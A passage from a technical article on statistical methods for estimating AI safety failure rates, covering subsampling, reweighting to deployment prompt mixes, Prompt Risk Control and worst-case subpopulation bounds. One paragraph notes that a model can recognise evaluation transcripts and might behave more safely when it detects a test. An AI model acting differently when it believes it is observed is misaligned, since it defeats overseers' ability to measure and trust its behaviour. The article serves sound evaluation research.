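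Small resamples therefore have no advantage for estimating a failure rate. Bickel and colleagues prove that they usually make estimates somewhat less accurate when the ordinary bootstrap works. Small resamples also don't help when an evaluation finds no failures.

### Statistics that need smaller resamples

Smaller resamples are worth using for some statistics on which the ordinary bootstrap fails. Suppose that two categories of 200 prompts each have the same true failure rate, 6%, and the evaluator wants an interval for the higher one. Chance will separate the observed rates by about two points on average. Ordinary resamples of 200 prompts per category add about the same amount of noise, so they preserve much of this accidental gap. In resamples of 20 prompts per category, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The two-point gap is small by comparison,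 so the resamples approximate the behavior of tied categories. Multiplying the deviations of the resampled estimates from the observed one by √(20/200) then rescales them to the full evaluation.

Subsampling is simple to justify because each subset drawn without replacement is a genuine sample of size m from the source distribution, as Politis, Romano and Wolf (2001) point out in *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling*. An ordinary bootstrap resample is instead a sample of size n from an estimate of that distribution, which makes the bootstrap unreliable for some statistics. Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, showed that subsampling requires little more than that the statistic's error, suitably scaled, converges to a fixed distribution as the sample grows. In the usual version, m must also grow, but more slowly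 than n, so that m/n approaches zero.

The m-out-of-n bootstrap requires somewhat stronger conditions, because a moderate number of repeated observations must not change the statistic much. Bickel and colleagues note that it has worked in all known realistic cases where the ordinary bootstrap fails. One such case is the highest or lowest value in a sample. Ordinary resamples reproduce the observed maximum about 63% of the time, but resamples of 80 from 400 do so only 18% of the time.

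Drawing smaller resamples only partly fixes the problem at realistic sample sizes. Bickel and colleagues simulated nominal 90% bounds for the lower limit of a distribution. With 400 observations, coverage was 75% for the ordinary bootstrap and 86% for resamples of 80. With 100 observations, coverage was 75% for the ordinary bootstrap, 82% for resamples of 40, and 87% for resamples of 16.

The scaling factor must also match the statistic. In that simulation, the gap between the lowest observation and the true limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, so the right factor is m/n. For the highest risk of any prompt, the rate depends on how sparse prompts are near the maximum. An evaluator who doesn't know the rate has to estimate it to rescale correctly.

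In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) apply the m-out-of-n bootstrap to leaderboards, where the top score is too high on average for the same reason as the worst category's failure rate. In each resample, they rank the models again and record how far the new leader's resampled score exceeds its score on all tasks. They average these excesses, multiply by √(m/n), and subtract the result from the published top score. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%.

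To check the method, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The same calculation should work for the worst of several categories, as long as each category has enough prompts for a small resample to contain some failures.

Nobody has a general rule for choosing m. If m is too large, accidental gaps still look real, and if it is too small, noise hides real gaps. Xu and colleagues use n^0.9, which is 268 of the 500 tasks. That is more than half, although their theory assumes a vanishing fraction. They report that other choices gave broadly similar results. An evaluator can repeat the calculation for several values of m and distrust the result if it keeps changing.

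### Random weights

A subset gives the chosen prompts equal weight and the others none. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, an early study of how a benchmark's composition affects its results, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) used more general weights. They tested between 8 and 14 models on each of four benchmarks covering logical inference, common sense and summarization. The models were from the era of GPT-4 and Llama 2, and none of the benchmarks measured safety.

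The Microsoft researchers started with permutation tests, shuffling each model's results across prompts. This keeps the model's average but removes any connection between its results and those of other models on the same prompt. On several measures, the real results for different prompts resembled each other more than the shuffled ones did, and the researchers concluded that performance is correlated across prompts. But some questions are hard for most models even when questions are drawn independently, and shuffling removes that shared difficulty too, so the tests don't show that the prompts came in families of related prompts.

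They then grouped prompts with similar patterns of results and either kept one representative per group or weighted prompts by their distance from the representative. Some models moved as many as five places in the ranking. Keeping only the representatives makes the benchmark smaller, so chance probably contributed to these changes.

Finally, they drew 100,000 random sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1, with every such set equally likely. A model's score changed by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and up to 3% on the fourth. On one benchmark, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws.

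These random weights are a known procedure under another name. Rubin (1981), in *The Bayesian Bootstrap*, proposed a method that simulates which values of a statistic are plausible given the data. An ordinary bootstrap gives each prompt a whole-number weight, the number of times it was drawn. The Bayesian bootstrap instead draws continuous weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1, and its uniform version is the one that Ailem and colleagues used. For a failure rate, the resulting standard deviation is

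√( r(1 − r)/(n + 1) )

which is 1.19 points in the 400-prompt evaluation, almost identical to the ordinary standard error.

Most of the 10% range is therefore probably sampling noise. With 1,000 to 1,200 questions in each benchmark, random weights should produce a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 points. In 100,000 draws from a bell curve that wide, the highest and lowest values are about 10 to 12 points apart. More draws would widen the range, and more questions would narrow it. The top two models swapped places, which means 1,200 questions were too few to rank them reliably. A paired comparison would also have shown this.

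Large changes in the mix of prompts almost never occur in the draws, even though uniform weights allow any mix. Category C makes up 20% of the prompts in the example. Under random prompt weights, its total weight has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, because the high and low weights of its 80 prompts largely cancel out. The users described in the first section send category C prompts 40% of the time, which is ten standard deviations above the mean, so even 100,000 draws won't contain a mix like theirs.

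Drawing random weights for whole categories gives a very different result, with a mean failure rate of 7.9% and a standard deviation of 2.7 points if all combinations of the three weights are equally likely. The mean is above 6% because the categories now count equally on average, while category A, the safest, supplied half of the prompts. This spread reflects changes in the mix, but its size depends on an arbitrary choice of α, the Dirichlet distribution setting that controls how unequal the weights tend to be. The standard deviation is 1.0 point at α = 10, where the weights stay close to equal, and 4.7 points at α = 0.1, where one category usually dominates.

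*BenchScope* (2026) found the same sensitivity in a ranking that combined six benchmarks. Random weights changed the top model in 12% of draws with α = 10, 38% with α = 1, and 63% with α = 0.1. These percentages are not the probability that a real change in priorities would change the winner, because estimating that requires evidence about which weights are likely. Methods that model future shifts as random, described in a later section, have the same difficulty. An evaluator who knows the target mix can use it instead of random weights.

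### Subsets built to differ

Random subsets average out the differences between kinds of prompts. To find out whether these differences matter, the evaluator can group the prompts by a property that might change in deployment, such as harm category, language, source or date written, and compare the groups' failure rates.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the question subsets used in general benchmarks. It assembled 100 test sets of 1,000 questions with each of four methods: random sampling, sampling stratified by subject, and matching the subject mix of either of two other evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Scores and rankings changed systematically with the subject mix.

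The comparison still needs a measure of noise, because small groups differ by chance. Ten languages with 40 prompts each and the same true failure rate of 6% would have observed rates with a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. An evaluator can estimate how much the true rates vary by subtracting the expected noise:

variance between true group rates ≈ variance between observed rates − average sampling variance of a group's rate

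If the result is near zero or negative, the data show no clear difference between groups. When the groups are small, this is only weak evidence that they don't differ.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rebuilt benchmarks around questions that don't favour particular families of models, to see whether close rankings would change. As a baseline, it used matched random subsets, which show how much rankings change merely because the questions are different.

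In the 400-prompt evaluation, category C has 12 failures in 80 prompts. Only about 1 in 1,500 random subsets of 80 prompts has that many, so chance is a poor explanation if the prompts are independent. If the prompts come in families, the fair comparison is with random sets of eight whole families. For the earlier pattern of failures, the failure rate has a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points across those sets, compared with 2.4 across random subsets of prompts. Category C's rate is then 2.2 standard deviations above the average rather than 3.8, which is much weaker evidence that its prompts are harder.

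Translating the same 100 requests into each language removes part of this noise, because the evaluator can compare languages request by request, as in the paired comparison of two models. If each language has its own requests, a difference in failure rates might come from the topics rather than the language. Comparing prompts by date has a similar problem, because newer prompts often come from different authors and target newer weaknesses. An evaluator who tries many groupings also needs the correction for multiple comparisons described earlier.

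### Leaving one group out

Another approach is to remove one prompt family at a time and recompute the failure rate, which shows how much the result depends on that family. In the example, the rate falls to 4.9% without one of the families with five failures, and rises to 6.2% without a family with no failures.

This range is narrow because any two of the reduced sets share nearly all of their prompts. The standard deviation of the 40 reduced rates is 0.32 points. The jackknife, an older relative of the bootstrap, multiplies it by the square root of the number of families minus one, here √39, to get a standard error of 2.0 points, about the same as the earlier clustered standard error. Reporting the unscaled range as a measure of robustness repeats the mistake of reading results from random subsets that way.

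A more demanding test leaves out one category and predicts its failure rate from the others. Predicting category C from A and B gives 3.75%, but its actual rate is 15%. Predicting category A from B and C gives 10%, but its actual rate is 2%. Predictions for an untested fourth category could easily be just as wrong.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran this kind of test on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. In ordinary cross-validation, which tests each classifier on new prompts from the datasets it was trained on, a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUC of 0.996. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.) When Fomin held out a whole dataset from training and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and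 0.165.

Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could succeed partly by recognizing a dataset's style. Another classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. Random splits hide this problem because they put prompts from every dataset in both the training and test sets.

Fomin's figures are more relevant to tools the evaluator fits to data, such as an automatic judge or a model that predicts failures, than to failure rates. The evaluator should test such a tool on at least one source that wasn't used to build it. Calculating a failure rate involves no training, so the figures don't indicate how much a model's rate would change on new prompts.

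Leaving out whole benchmarks can also show that a conclusion is fragile. When *BenchScope* removed MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, the overall ranking barely changed, but the top model dropped to fourth. MMLU-Pro overlapped heavily with another benchmark in the set, so the combined score had in effect counted the same ability twice.

### Prompts that the evaluation lacks

Every method described so far reuses prompts that already have results. In January 2026, researchers showed how much this can miss by writing 200 new versions of a widely published scenario in which a model has an opportunity to help with insider trading. All the versions kept the original meaning, but 50 were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Each model answered every version 100 times, and a response counted as a failure if the model helped instead of refusing.

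Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3 failed on more than 85% of attempts at the published prompt but only 1% of attempts at shorter versions. Qwen 3's failure rate was 0% on much shorter versions and about 30% on slightly shorter ones.

If an evaluator had only the much shorter versions of the prompt, every subset of Llama 3's results would show a failure rate near 1%, whether the evaluator drew the subset at random, weighted it or left versions out. An evaluator with only the published prompt would see a rate above 85%, with a standard error of less than 4 points for 100 responses. Both would report narrow intervals, but the intervals would be more than 80 points apart for requests with the same meaning.

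The cause is uncertain. The researchers suspect that the published scenario entered the models' training data and made failures more likely on prompts like it. But rewordings of about the same length also had high failure rates, so exact memorization can't be the whole explanation. Shorter versions may also put less pressure on the model, even if the request is the same. One scenario isn't enough to tell how common such large differences are.

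To test whether wording affects the failure rate, an evaluator could pick 50 of the 400 prompts at random, have someone who hasn't seen the results reword each one several times at different lengths, and compare the failure rates on the old and new wordings. A clear difference would mean that the original failure rate depends partly on the original wording. Similar rates would support extending the result to new wordings of the same requests, but not to untested requests.

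## Reweighting results to a known deployment mix

A company may know from its records what its users ask about, even if nobody has tested the model on their prompts. If users send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluation contains, but in different proportions, the evaluator can estimate the failure rate in deployment from the existing results by giving more weight to the kinds that are more common among users than in the evaluation. The reweighted rate is usually less precise than the original. It can also be badly wrong if users' prompts cause more failures than the evaluator's prompts of the same kind.

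### Importance weights

Let S(x) be the probability of drawing prompt x from the source distribution and T(x) its probability under the target distribution. The target failure rate is the average of p(x) over the target distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by S(x) turns it into an average over the source distribution:

target failure rate = sum of T(x) p(x) = sum of S(x) × [T(x) / S(x)] × p(x)

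The ratio w(x) = T(x)/S(x) is the importance weight. The evaluated prompts come from the source distribution, so they can estimate this average:

estimate = (sum of weights of the failed prompts) / (sum of all weights)

The derivation needs two conditions. First, a prompt's failure probability p(x) must be the same in both settings, which requires the same model, instructions, tools and judge. Second, S(x) must be above zero wherever T(x) is, because otherwise the ratio is undefined. If users send prompts that the source distribution never produces, reweighting the other prompts can't account for failures on them.

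Evaluators usually group prompts into categories because nobody can estimate the probability of each individual prompt. The weight of a category is its share of the target distribution divided by its share of the evaluation. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. It requires only that each category's average failure rate be the same in the evaluation and the target distribution, and that every target category appear in the evaluation.

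Suppose that the 400-prompt evaluation has to predict failures in a service where 60% of prompts belong to category C:

| Category | Share of evaluation | Share of target | Weight | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 2.0% | 0.4 points |
| B | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 6.7% | 1.3 points |
| C | 20% | 60% | 3 | 15.0% | 9.0 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 10.7% |

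Reweighting raises the rate from 6% to 10.7% without changing any labels. Broadwater estimates the number of incidents by multiplying the expected number of queries by a failure rate that counts every test prompt equally, and describes the result as a first-order approximation. For a million queries to this service, the unweighted rate would give 60,000 expected failures and the reweighted rate about 107,000.

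### The cost in precision

With independent prompts and known target shares, the variance of the reweighted rate is

variance = sum over categories of (target share)² × r(1 − r) / (prompts in the category)

where r is the category's failure rate. The standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 10.7% plus or minus 4.8 points, or 5.9% to 15.5%. The original interval extended only 2.3 points to either side. Category C accounts for 96% of the variance, because its 80 prompts now have to represent 60% of the traffic.

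A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which is 400² / 805, or about 199. The formula assumes that labels vary equally in all categories. Here the largest weights fall on the category whose labels vary most, and the estimate is only as precise as one from about 160 prompts drawn directly from the target distribution.

Prompt families reduce the precision further. With a design effect of 2.8 in every category, the interval becomes 10.7% plus or minus 8 points, equivalent to about 57 independent target prompts. This interval is still too narrow because category C has only eight families. Using the t multiplier for eight families, 2.36, widens it to plus or minus 9.7 points.

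Adding prompts to category C would reduce the standard error most. Another 160 independent prompts there would lower it from 2.4 to 1.5 points. An evaluator who had known the target mix in advance could have reached about the same precision with 400 prompts in total by writing 80 for A, 80 for B and 240 for C.

When an evaluation finds no failures, the bootstrap interval is still just zero after reweighting. But the failure rate in deployment can't exceed the failure rate on the source prompts times the largest weight, so the evaluator can multiply an upper bound on the source rate by that weight. If 400 independent prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the source rate is about 0.75%. With a largest weight of 3, the upper bound for deployment is about 2.2%.

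### Bootstrapping a reweighted rate

The bootstrap becomes useful when the weights are themselves estimates:

1. Draw resampling units from the evaluation as before, within each category if the evaluator fixed its size in advance.
2. If the target shares come from a sample of user prompts, resample those prompts too and recompute the shares. If some users contributed several prompts, draw whole users.
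3. Recompute every weight from the new shares.
4. Compute the reweighted failure rate.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Recomputing the weights matters when category counts vary between resamples. A resample might contain 90 prompts from category C instead of 80. With the old weight of 3, those prompts would represent 67.5% of the traffic, while the recomputed weight keeps them at 60%. In the example, keeping the old weights and dividing by 400 would raise the standard error from 2.4 to 2.6 points. If a category has only three prompts, about 5% of resamples drawn across all categories will contain none of them, which leaves the category's weight undefined. Drawing within categories avoids this, but three prompts are still too few to estimate a failure rate well.

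Estimating the mix adds little uncertainty here. If the target shares came from a random sample of 100 user prompts, the standard error would rise from 2.45 to 2.51 points. The categories' failure rates differ by at most 13 points, so small errors in the shares hardly affect the overall rate. A log that omits some users is a bigger danger, and resampling can't reveal the omission.

### How categories mislead

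Prompts in the same category can differ a lot. If the model fails on 25% of users' category C prompts instead of 15%, the target rate is 16.7%, which is above the 95% interval for independent prompts. Each percentage point of error in category C's rate changes the overall rate by 0.6 points.

Finer categories make equal failure rates more plausible. An evaluator could split category C by topic, language and length of conversation, so that long conversations in one language represent only others like them. But each division leaves fewer prompts per category and produces more extreme weights. Divisions are useful when both the failure rate and the mix change along them. Dividing by a property that doesn't affect failures reduces precision without removing any error.

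The shares can be wrong too, especially for rare kinds of request. Suppose category C makes up 0.5% of a log, and a classifier correctly identifies all of those prompts but also assigns 1% of the other prompts to C. The measured share is then about 1.5%, which roughly triples the estimated number of category C failures. The same problem arises, but is harder to notice, when people label the test prompts and the user prompts by different rules.

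Some user prompts may fit none of the categories. If 5% of the traffic in the example lies outside A, B and C, and the other 95% follows the assumed mix, the overall rate could be anywhere from 10.2%, if the uncovered prompts never cause failures, to 15.2%, if they always do. Spreading the 5% over the three categories would give a single number, but would require assuming that untested prompts behave like tested ones.

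### Multiplying benchmark rates by prevalence

Published benchmark results allow a simplified version of post-stratification. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes the formula

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

It takes refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and category shares from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. For Claude 3 Haiku the results are:

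| Category | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat queries | Calibrated frequency per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results of the last two categories. Its appendix lists them as above, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

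The refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, but the calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about 1,000. The paper claims that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one category but not for a total across categories. Claude 3 Opus refused slightly more of the whole benchmark than Haiku (84.4% against 82.7%), but it refused less of the sexual content, and its four calibrated frequencies add up to about 2,000 per 100,000 queries, compared with about 1,280 for Haiku.

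Each frequency contributes to one term of the target failure rate, and most of the other terms are missing. At least 93% of WildChat queries fall outside the four categories. If only 0.1% of those queries produced harmful responses, they would add at least 93 failures per 100,000 queries, far more than self-harm and hate combined.

The formula also assumes that a model refuses WildChat queries as often as benchmark prompts in the same category, and that anything short of a refusal is a failure, including the ambiguous responses that get half marks in AIR 2024. Williams and colleagues measured between 53 and 110 disallowed sexual responses per 100,000 in ChatGPT's traffic with four GPT-5 models. The gap between that range and 1,150 is a reason not to read 1,150 as a forecast, but it doesn't show which assumption fails, because the models, users and scoring rules all differ.

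The paper gives no confidence intervals for this calculation. The published self-harm refusal rates are all multiples of 1/90, so that category probably has 90 prompts, of which Haiku failed to refuse two. The Wilson interval for two in 90 runs from 0.6% to 7.7%, so the frequency could be between 0.3 and 4 per 100,000 even if the WildChat share were exact. The paper acknowledges WildChat's sampling bias and says its aim is to show how much prevalence matters, not to estimate risk precisely.

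A second calculation in the paper, which tested chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers, includes the number of users in the weights. In scenarios about suicide attempts resulting in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the paper assumes that it reaches 59% of these users and Claude 3%. This estimate can help a regulator decide where to look first, but a higher burden doesn't mean that a model is less safe per conversation.

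### Weights estimated by a classifier

If no list of categories seems adequate, the evaluator can train a classifier to tell source prompts from target prompts. Let c(x) be its estimate of the probability that prompt x came from the target set. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)) × (number of source prompts / number of target prompts)

The main advantage is that the target prompts need no failure labels. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses a related method to predict a language model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on an old one. It fits one neural network to the source prompts and another to the target prompts, instead of using a classifier, and derives the weights from the probabilities the networks assign.

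Small errors in c(x) can produce large errors in the weights. With equal numbers of source and target prompts, c = 0.95 gives a weight of 19 and c = 0.98 a weight of 49. The evaluator should therefore compute each prompt's weight with a classifier trained on other prompts, and refit the classifier in every bootstrap resample. Copies of a prompt within a resample must not be split between the training data and the prompts being weighted, or the classifier will be trained on prompts it is then used to weight. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but moves it towards the source mix.

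Reweighting works poorly when a classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly, because the sets then barely overlap. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real use. If a classifier separated the 400 prompts from user prompts equally well, about four of the 400 would look like real use, and those four would have to represent 95% of the traffic. Each would have a weight of about 95, and the effective sample size would be between four and five.

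The comparison isn't exact, since GPT-5.2 saw the responses as well as the prompts, and many of the evaluations tested ability rather than safety. Its reasoning also relied on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. If a cue doesn't affect failures, the evaluator can remove it before training the classifier to recover some precision. But if the tested model behaves more safely when it recognizes a test, the same request has a different failure rate in deployment, and weights can't correct for that.

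### Prompt Risk Control

An earlier method formally accounts for the uncertainty in estimated weights. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose chatbot instructions that keep a measure of risk below a limit with high probability. In that paper, "prompt" means the instruction text that the developer adds to every user query. The basic method assumes that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. An extension drops this assumption if the developer has a set of scored source queries and a random sample of unscored target queries.

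The extension first trains a classifier and computes a range for each query's weight, such that all the true weights lie within their ranges with probability at least 1 − δ_w. It then keeps each source query with probability w/b, where w is the midpoint of the query's range and b is at least as large as the largest weight. The remaining queries resemble a sample from the target distribution, so an ordinary bound for unweighted data applies to them with probability at least 1 − δ. The method then loosens this bound to allow for errors in the weights, and the result holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w.

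On average, n/b prompts remain. In the 400-prompt example, b is 3, so about 133 prompts remain, including all 80 from category C. This uses the data less efficiently than weighting, which had an effective sample size of 199.

The last step can cost far more. If ε is the width of the widest range for any weight, a bound on the failure rate rises by ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05 this adds 5.3 percentage points, which would swamp a failure rate of 1%. At ε = 0.5 the bound reaches 100%, and a single weight known only to lie between 2.75 and 3.25 is enough to cause that. (The appendix prints the correction with a minimum where it needs a maximum, and anyone implementing the method should change this.)

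Zollo and colleagues tested the extension on Flan-T5-XXL, an openly available language model. Their source was 40,000 scored queries from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and their target was 38,961 deliberately harmful queries from another Anthropic dataset. They set both error probabilities to 5%, for a guarantee of 90%, and bounded the median toxicity of the responses on a scale from 0 to 1:

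| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
| Bound that allows for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Actual value on target queries | 0.00083 |

The ordinary bound failed, though only by 6%, and the adjusted bound held but was about 19 times the actual value. This result is weak evidence about rare failures, because even on hostile queries the typical response was harmless, and the median of yes-or-no failure labels is zero whenever the model fails less than half the time. The guarantee also requires that a query's expected score doesn't change between source and target, and that the target sample is random.

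### How closely benchmarks resemble ordinary prompts

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. One measure of similarity was based on shared words and the other on a neural network's representation of the sentences:

| Comparison | Shared words | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
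| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were thus more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. This gap is partly due to how narrow the benchmarks are, since two real queries about unrelated subjects may have as little in common as a benchmark prompt and a real query. On measures of distance between whole collections, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so combining them doesn't approximate ordinary use.

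The distances can't be converted into failure rates, but no measurement is needed to reach Kaur's conclusion that an evaluation without failures puts no limit on the target failure rate unless something limits the weights. Suppose that the model always fails on a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the source distribution and 60% of the target. An evaluation with 400 prompts has a 67% chance of containing none of them. The model would then look safe even though it fails on most prompts in deployment.

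Kaur adds that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use. Real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, and a benchmark could be far from ordinary queries but close to what attackers send, as its designers intended. Testing this would require a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur doesn't believe exists. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

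### Drawing prompts from production

An evaluator with access to user prompts can avoid the problem by sampling them at random. Each kind of prompt then appears in proportion to its share of the traffic, so every weight is 1 and nobody has to define categories. The sample also includes harmless-looking prompts that no safety benchmark would contain.

For their simulation, Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Because they sampled turns, a conversation with 50 turns was 50 times as likely to contribute as one with a single turn. This weighting suits a failure rate per response, but estimating the share of users who ever encounter a failure would require different weights.

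The weights are equal only for the traffic that could enter the sample. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, other companies' use of the models through its API, its coding tool Codex, and conversations with attached files. Reweighting might extend the results to excluded users who ask for similar things, but it can't extend them to conversations with attached files, because the sample contains none.

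The sample also comes from past traffic. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their predictions with the simplest alternative, which assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. Their method was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so representative prompts seem most useful when the new model behaves differently. The typical rate also varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers suggest that the most recent traffic may be the best source.

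Outside evaluators rarely have such access. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI calls WildChat "a loose but useful proxy" for production data. Williams and colleagues reran three GPT-5 models on 100,000 WildChat conversations each. The rates predicted from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production prompts. The predictions were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for publishing their conversations. Reweighting could adjust its mix of topics, but it could not add newer uses that the dataset lacks, such as long tasks with software tools.

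For such tasks, representative prompts are not enough, because the model's behaviour also depends on files and services that the evaluator has to reproduce. In a separate test on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, one language model simulated the tools and another tried to pick the real record from a pair. The second model chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original record, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

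Weights are needed again when failures are rare. A uniform sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often in future and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose an automatic filter flags 1% of traffic, and the model fails on 2% of flagged prompts and 0.001% of the others, for a true overall failure rate of 0.021%. Testing 5,000 prompts of each kind, with weights of 0.02 and 1.98, gives a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, compared with 0.014 for 10,000 prompts drawn uniformly. But the 5,000 unflagged prompts will most likely contain no failures, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06% among unflagged prompts. The evaluator needs many more unflagged prompts, or independent evidence that the filter misses very little, to rule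 out such a rate.

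## Estimating risk when future prompts are unknown

Reweighting requires a known target mix of prompts, but an evaluator often has to report before the model has any users, and the users may change later. Estimating the failure rate in deployment then requires an assumption about which shifts can happen, and there are two common ways to quantify it. The worst-case approach finds the highest failure rate over a set of allowed shifts. The random-shift approach treats the source distribution as a random disturbance of the target and widens the interval to account for that disturbance.

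### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Suppose an evaluator doesn't know the target mix but assumes that no category will be more than twice as common among users as in the evaluation. The failure rate is then highest if category C doubles to 40% of the traffic and category B doubles to 60%. This mix has the same failure rate as the worst half of the evaluation, the 200 prompts in B and C, which produced 20 failures, a rate of 10%. If a category can become five times as common, the worst case is the worst fifth of the evaluation, which is category C with its rate of 15%.

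Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, give the general definition. They wrote it for models that predict outcomes such as disease, but it applies to any loss. Let μ(x) be the failure rate for prompts of kind x, and let h(x), between 0 and 1, be the share of those prompts that go into a subpopulation. For subpopulations that make up a fraction α of the source distribution,

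worst-case rate = maximum over h of (1/α) × average of h(x) μ(x), where h(x) averages α

Prompts of kind x are h(x)/α times as common in the subpopulation as in the source distribution, so no importance weight exceeds 1/α. Conversely, every target distribution whose weights never exceed 1/α corresponds to some choice of h. The failure rate is highest when we fill the subpopulation with the kinds that fail most often until it has the required size. This maximum is the average of μ(x) over the worst fraction α, which is the CVaR of μ(x).

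Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate it from an equivalent formula:

worst-case rate = minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of max(μ(x) − η, 0) ]

The best η is the lowest failure rate within the worst fraction. For the worst half of the example, this is category B's rate of 6.7%. Only category C has a higher rate, by 8.3 points, so the formula gives 6.7 + 0.2 × 8.3 / 0.5, or 10%.

| Worst fraction α | Largest weight | Only the category mix shifts | Any shift within the weight limit |
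|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 11.7% | 18% |
| 1/5 | 5 | 15% | 30% |

The third column assumes that each category keeps its failure rate. In the first section's second scenario, category C grew to 40% of the traffic and its failure rate rose to 25%. The overall rate was 12.6%, above the 10% in the table, even though no category's share of the traffic had more than doubled. The last column covers such changes because it applies the weight limit to individual labeled responses. For yes-or-no labels, the CVaR is the failure rate divided by α, up to 100%. This bound holds as long as neither the failures nor the passes of any kind become more than 1/α times as common. In the scenario, failures in category C rose from 3% of all responses to 10%, a factor of 3.3, for which the bound is 20%.

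To account for sampling error, the evaluator resamples prompts or families within each category, recomputes the category rates, ranks the categories again and recomputes the worst-case rate. For the worst half of the example, with independent prompts, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 5.9% to 14.1%. The upper limit also holds for every allowed target, because none has a failure rate above the worst-case rate. The lower limit applies only to the worst case, since the users' failure rate could be below 5.9% if they mostly send category A prompts.

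With many features instead of three categories, the evaluator needs a statistical model to predict μ(x), and its errors would bias the result. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore split the data into parts. For each part, they use a model fitted to the other parts to select the prompts with the highest predicted risk, then correct the model's predictions with the actual labels. When the selected prompts make up exactly the fraction α, the estimate is their observed failure rate. They use a normal interval instead of a bootstrap, and warn that small subpopulations need a lot of data and that a heavily smoothed model may miss small pockets of high risk.

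The method can also hold part of the distribution fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a sepsis-diagnosis model on 10,000 patients from one hospital. They let doctors' decisions to order laboratory tests vary but kept the mix of demographics and disease the same. Doctors ordered tests for 11% of patients at this hospital and 23% at a second one. In the first hospital's data, the worst-case 39% of patients for the model had a testing rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on them roughly matched its real accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison within one health network, and the researchers needed the second hospital's testing rate to choose the 39% figure.

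### Restricting shifts to plausible ones

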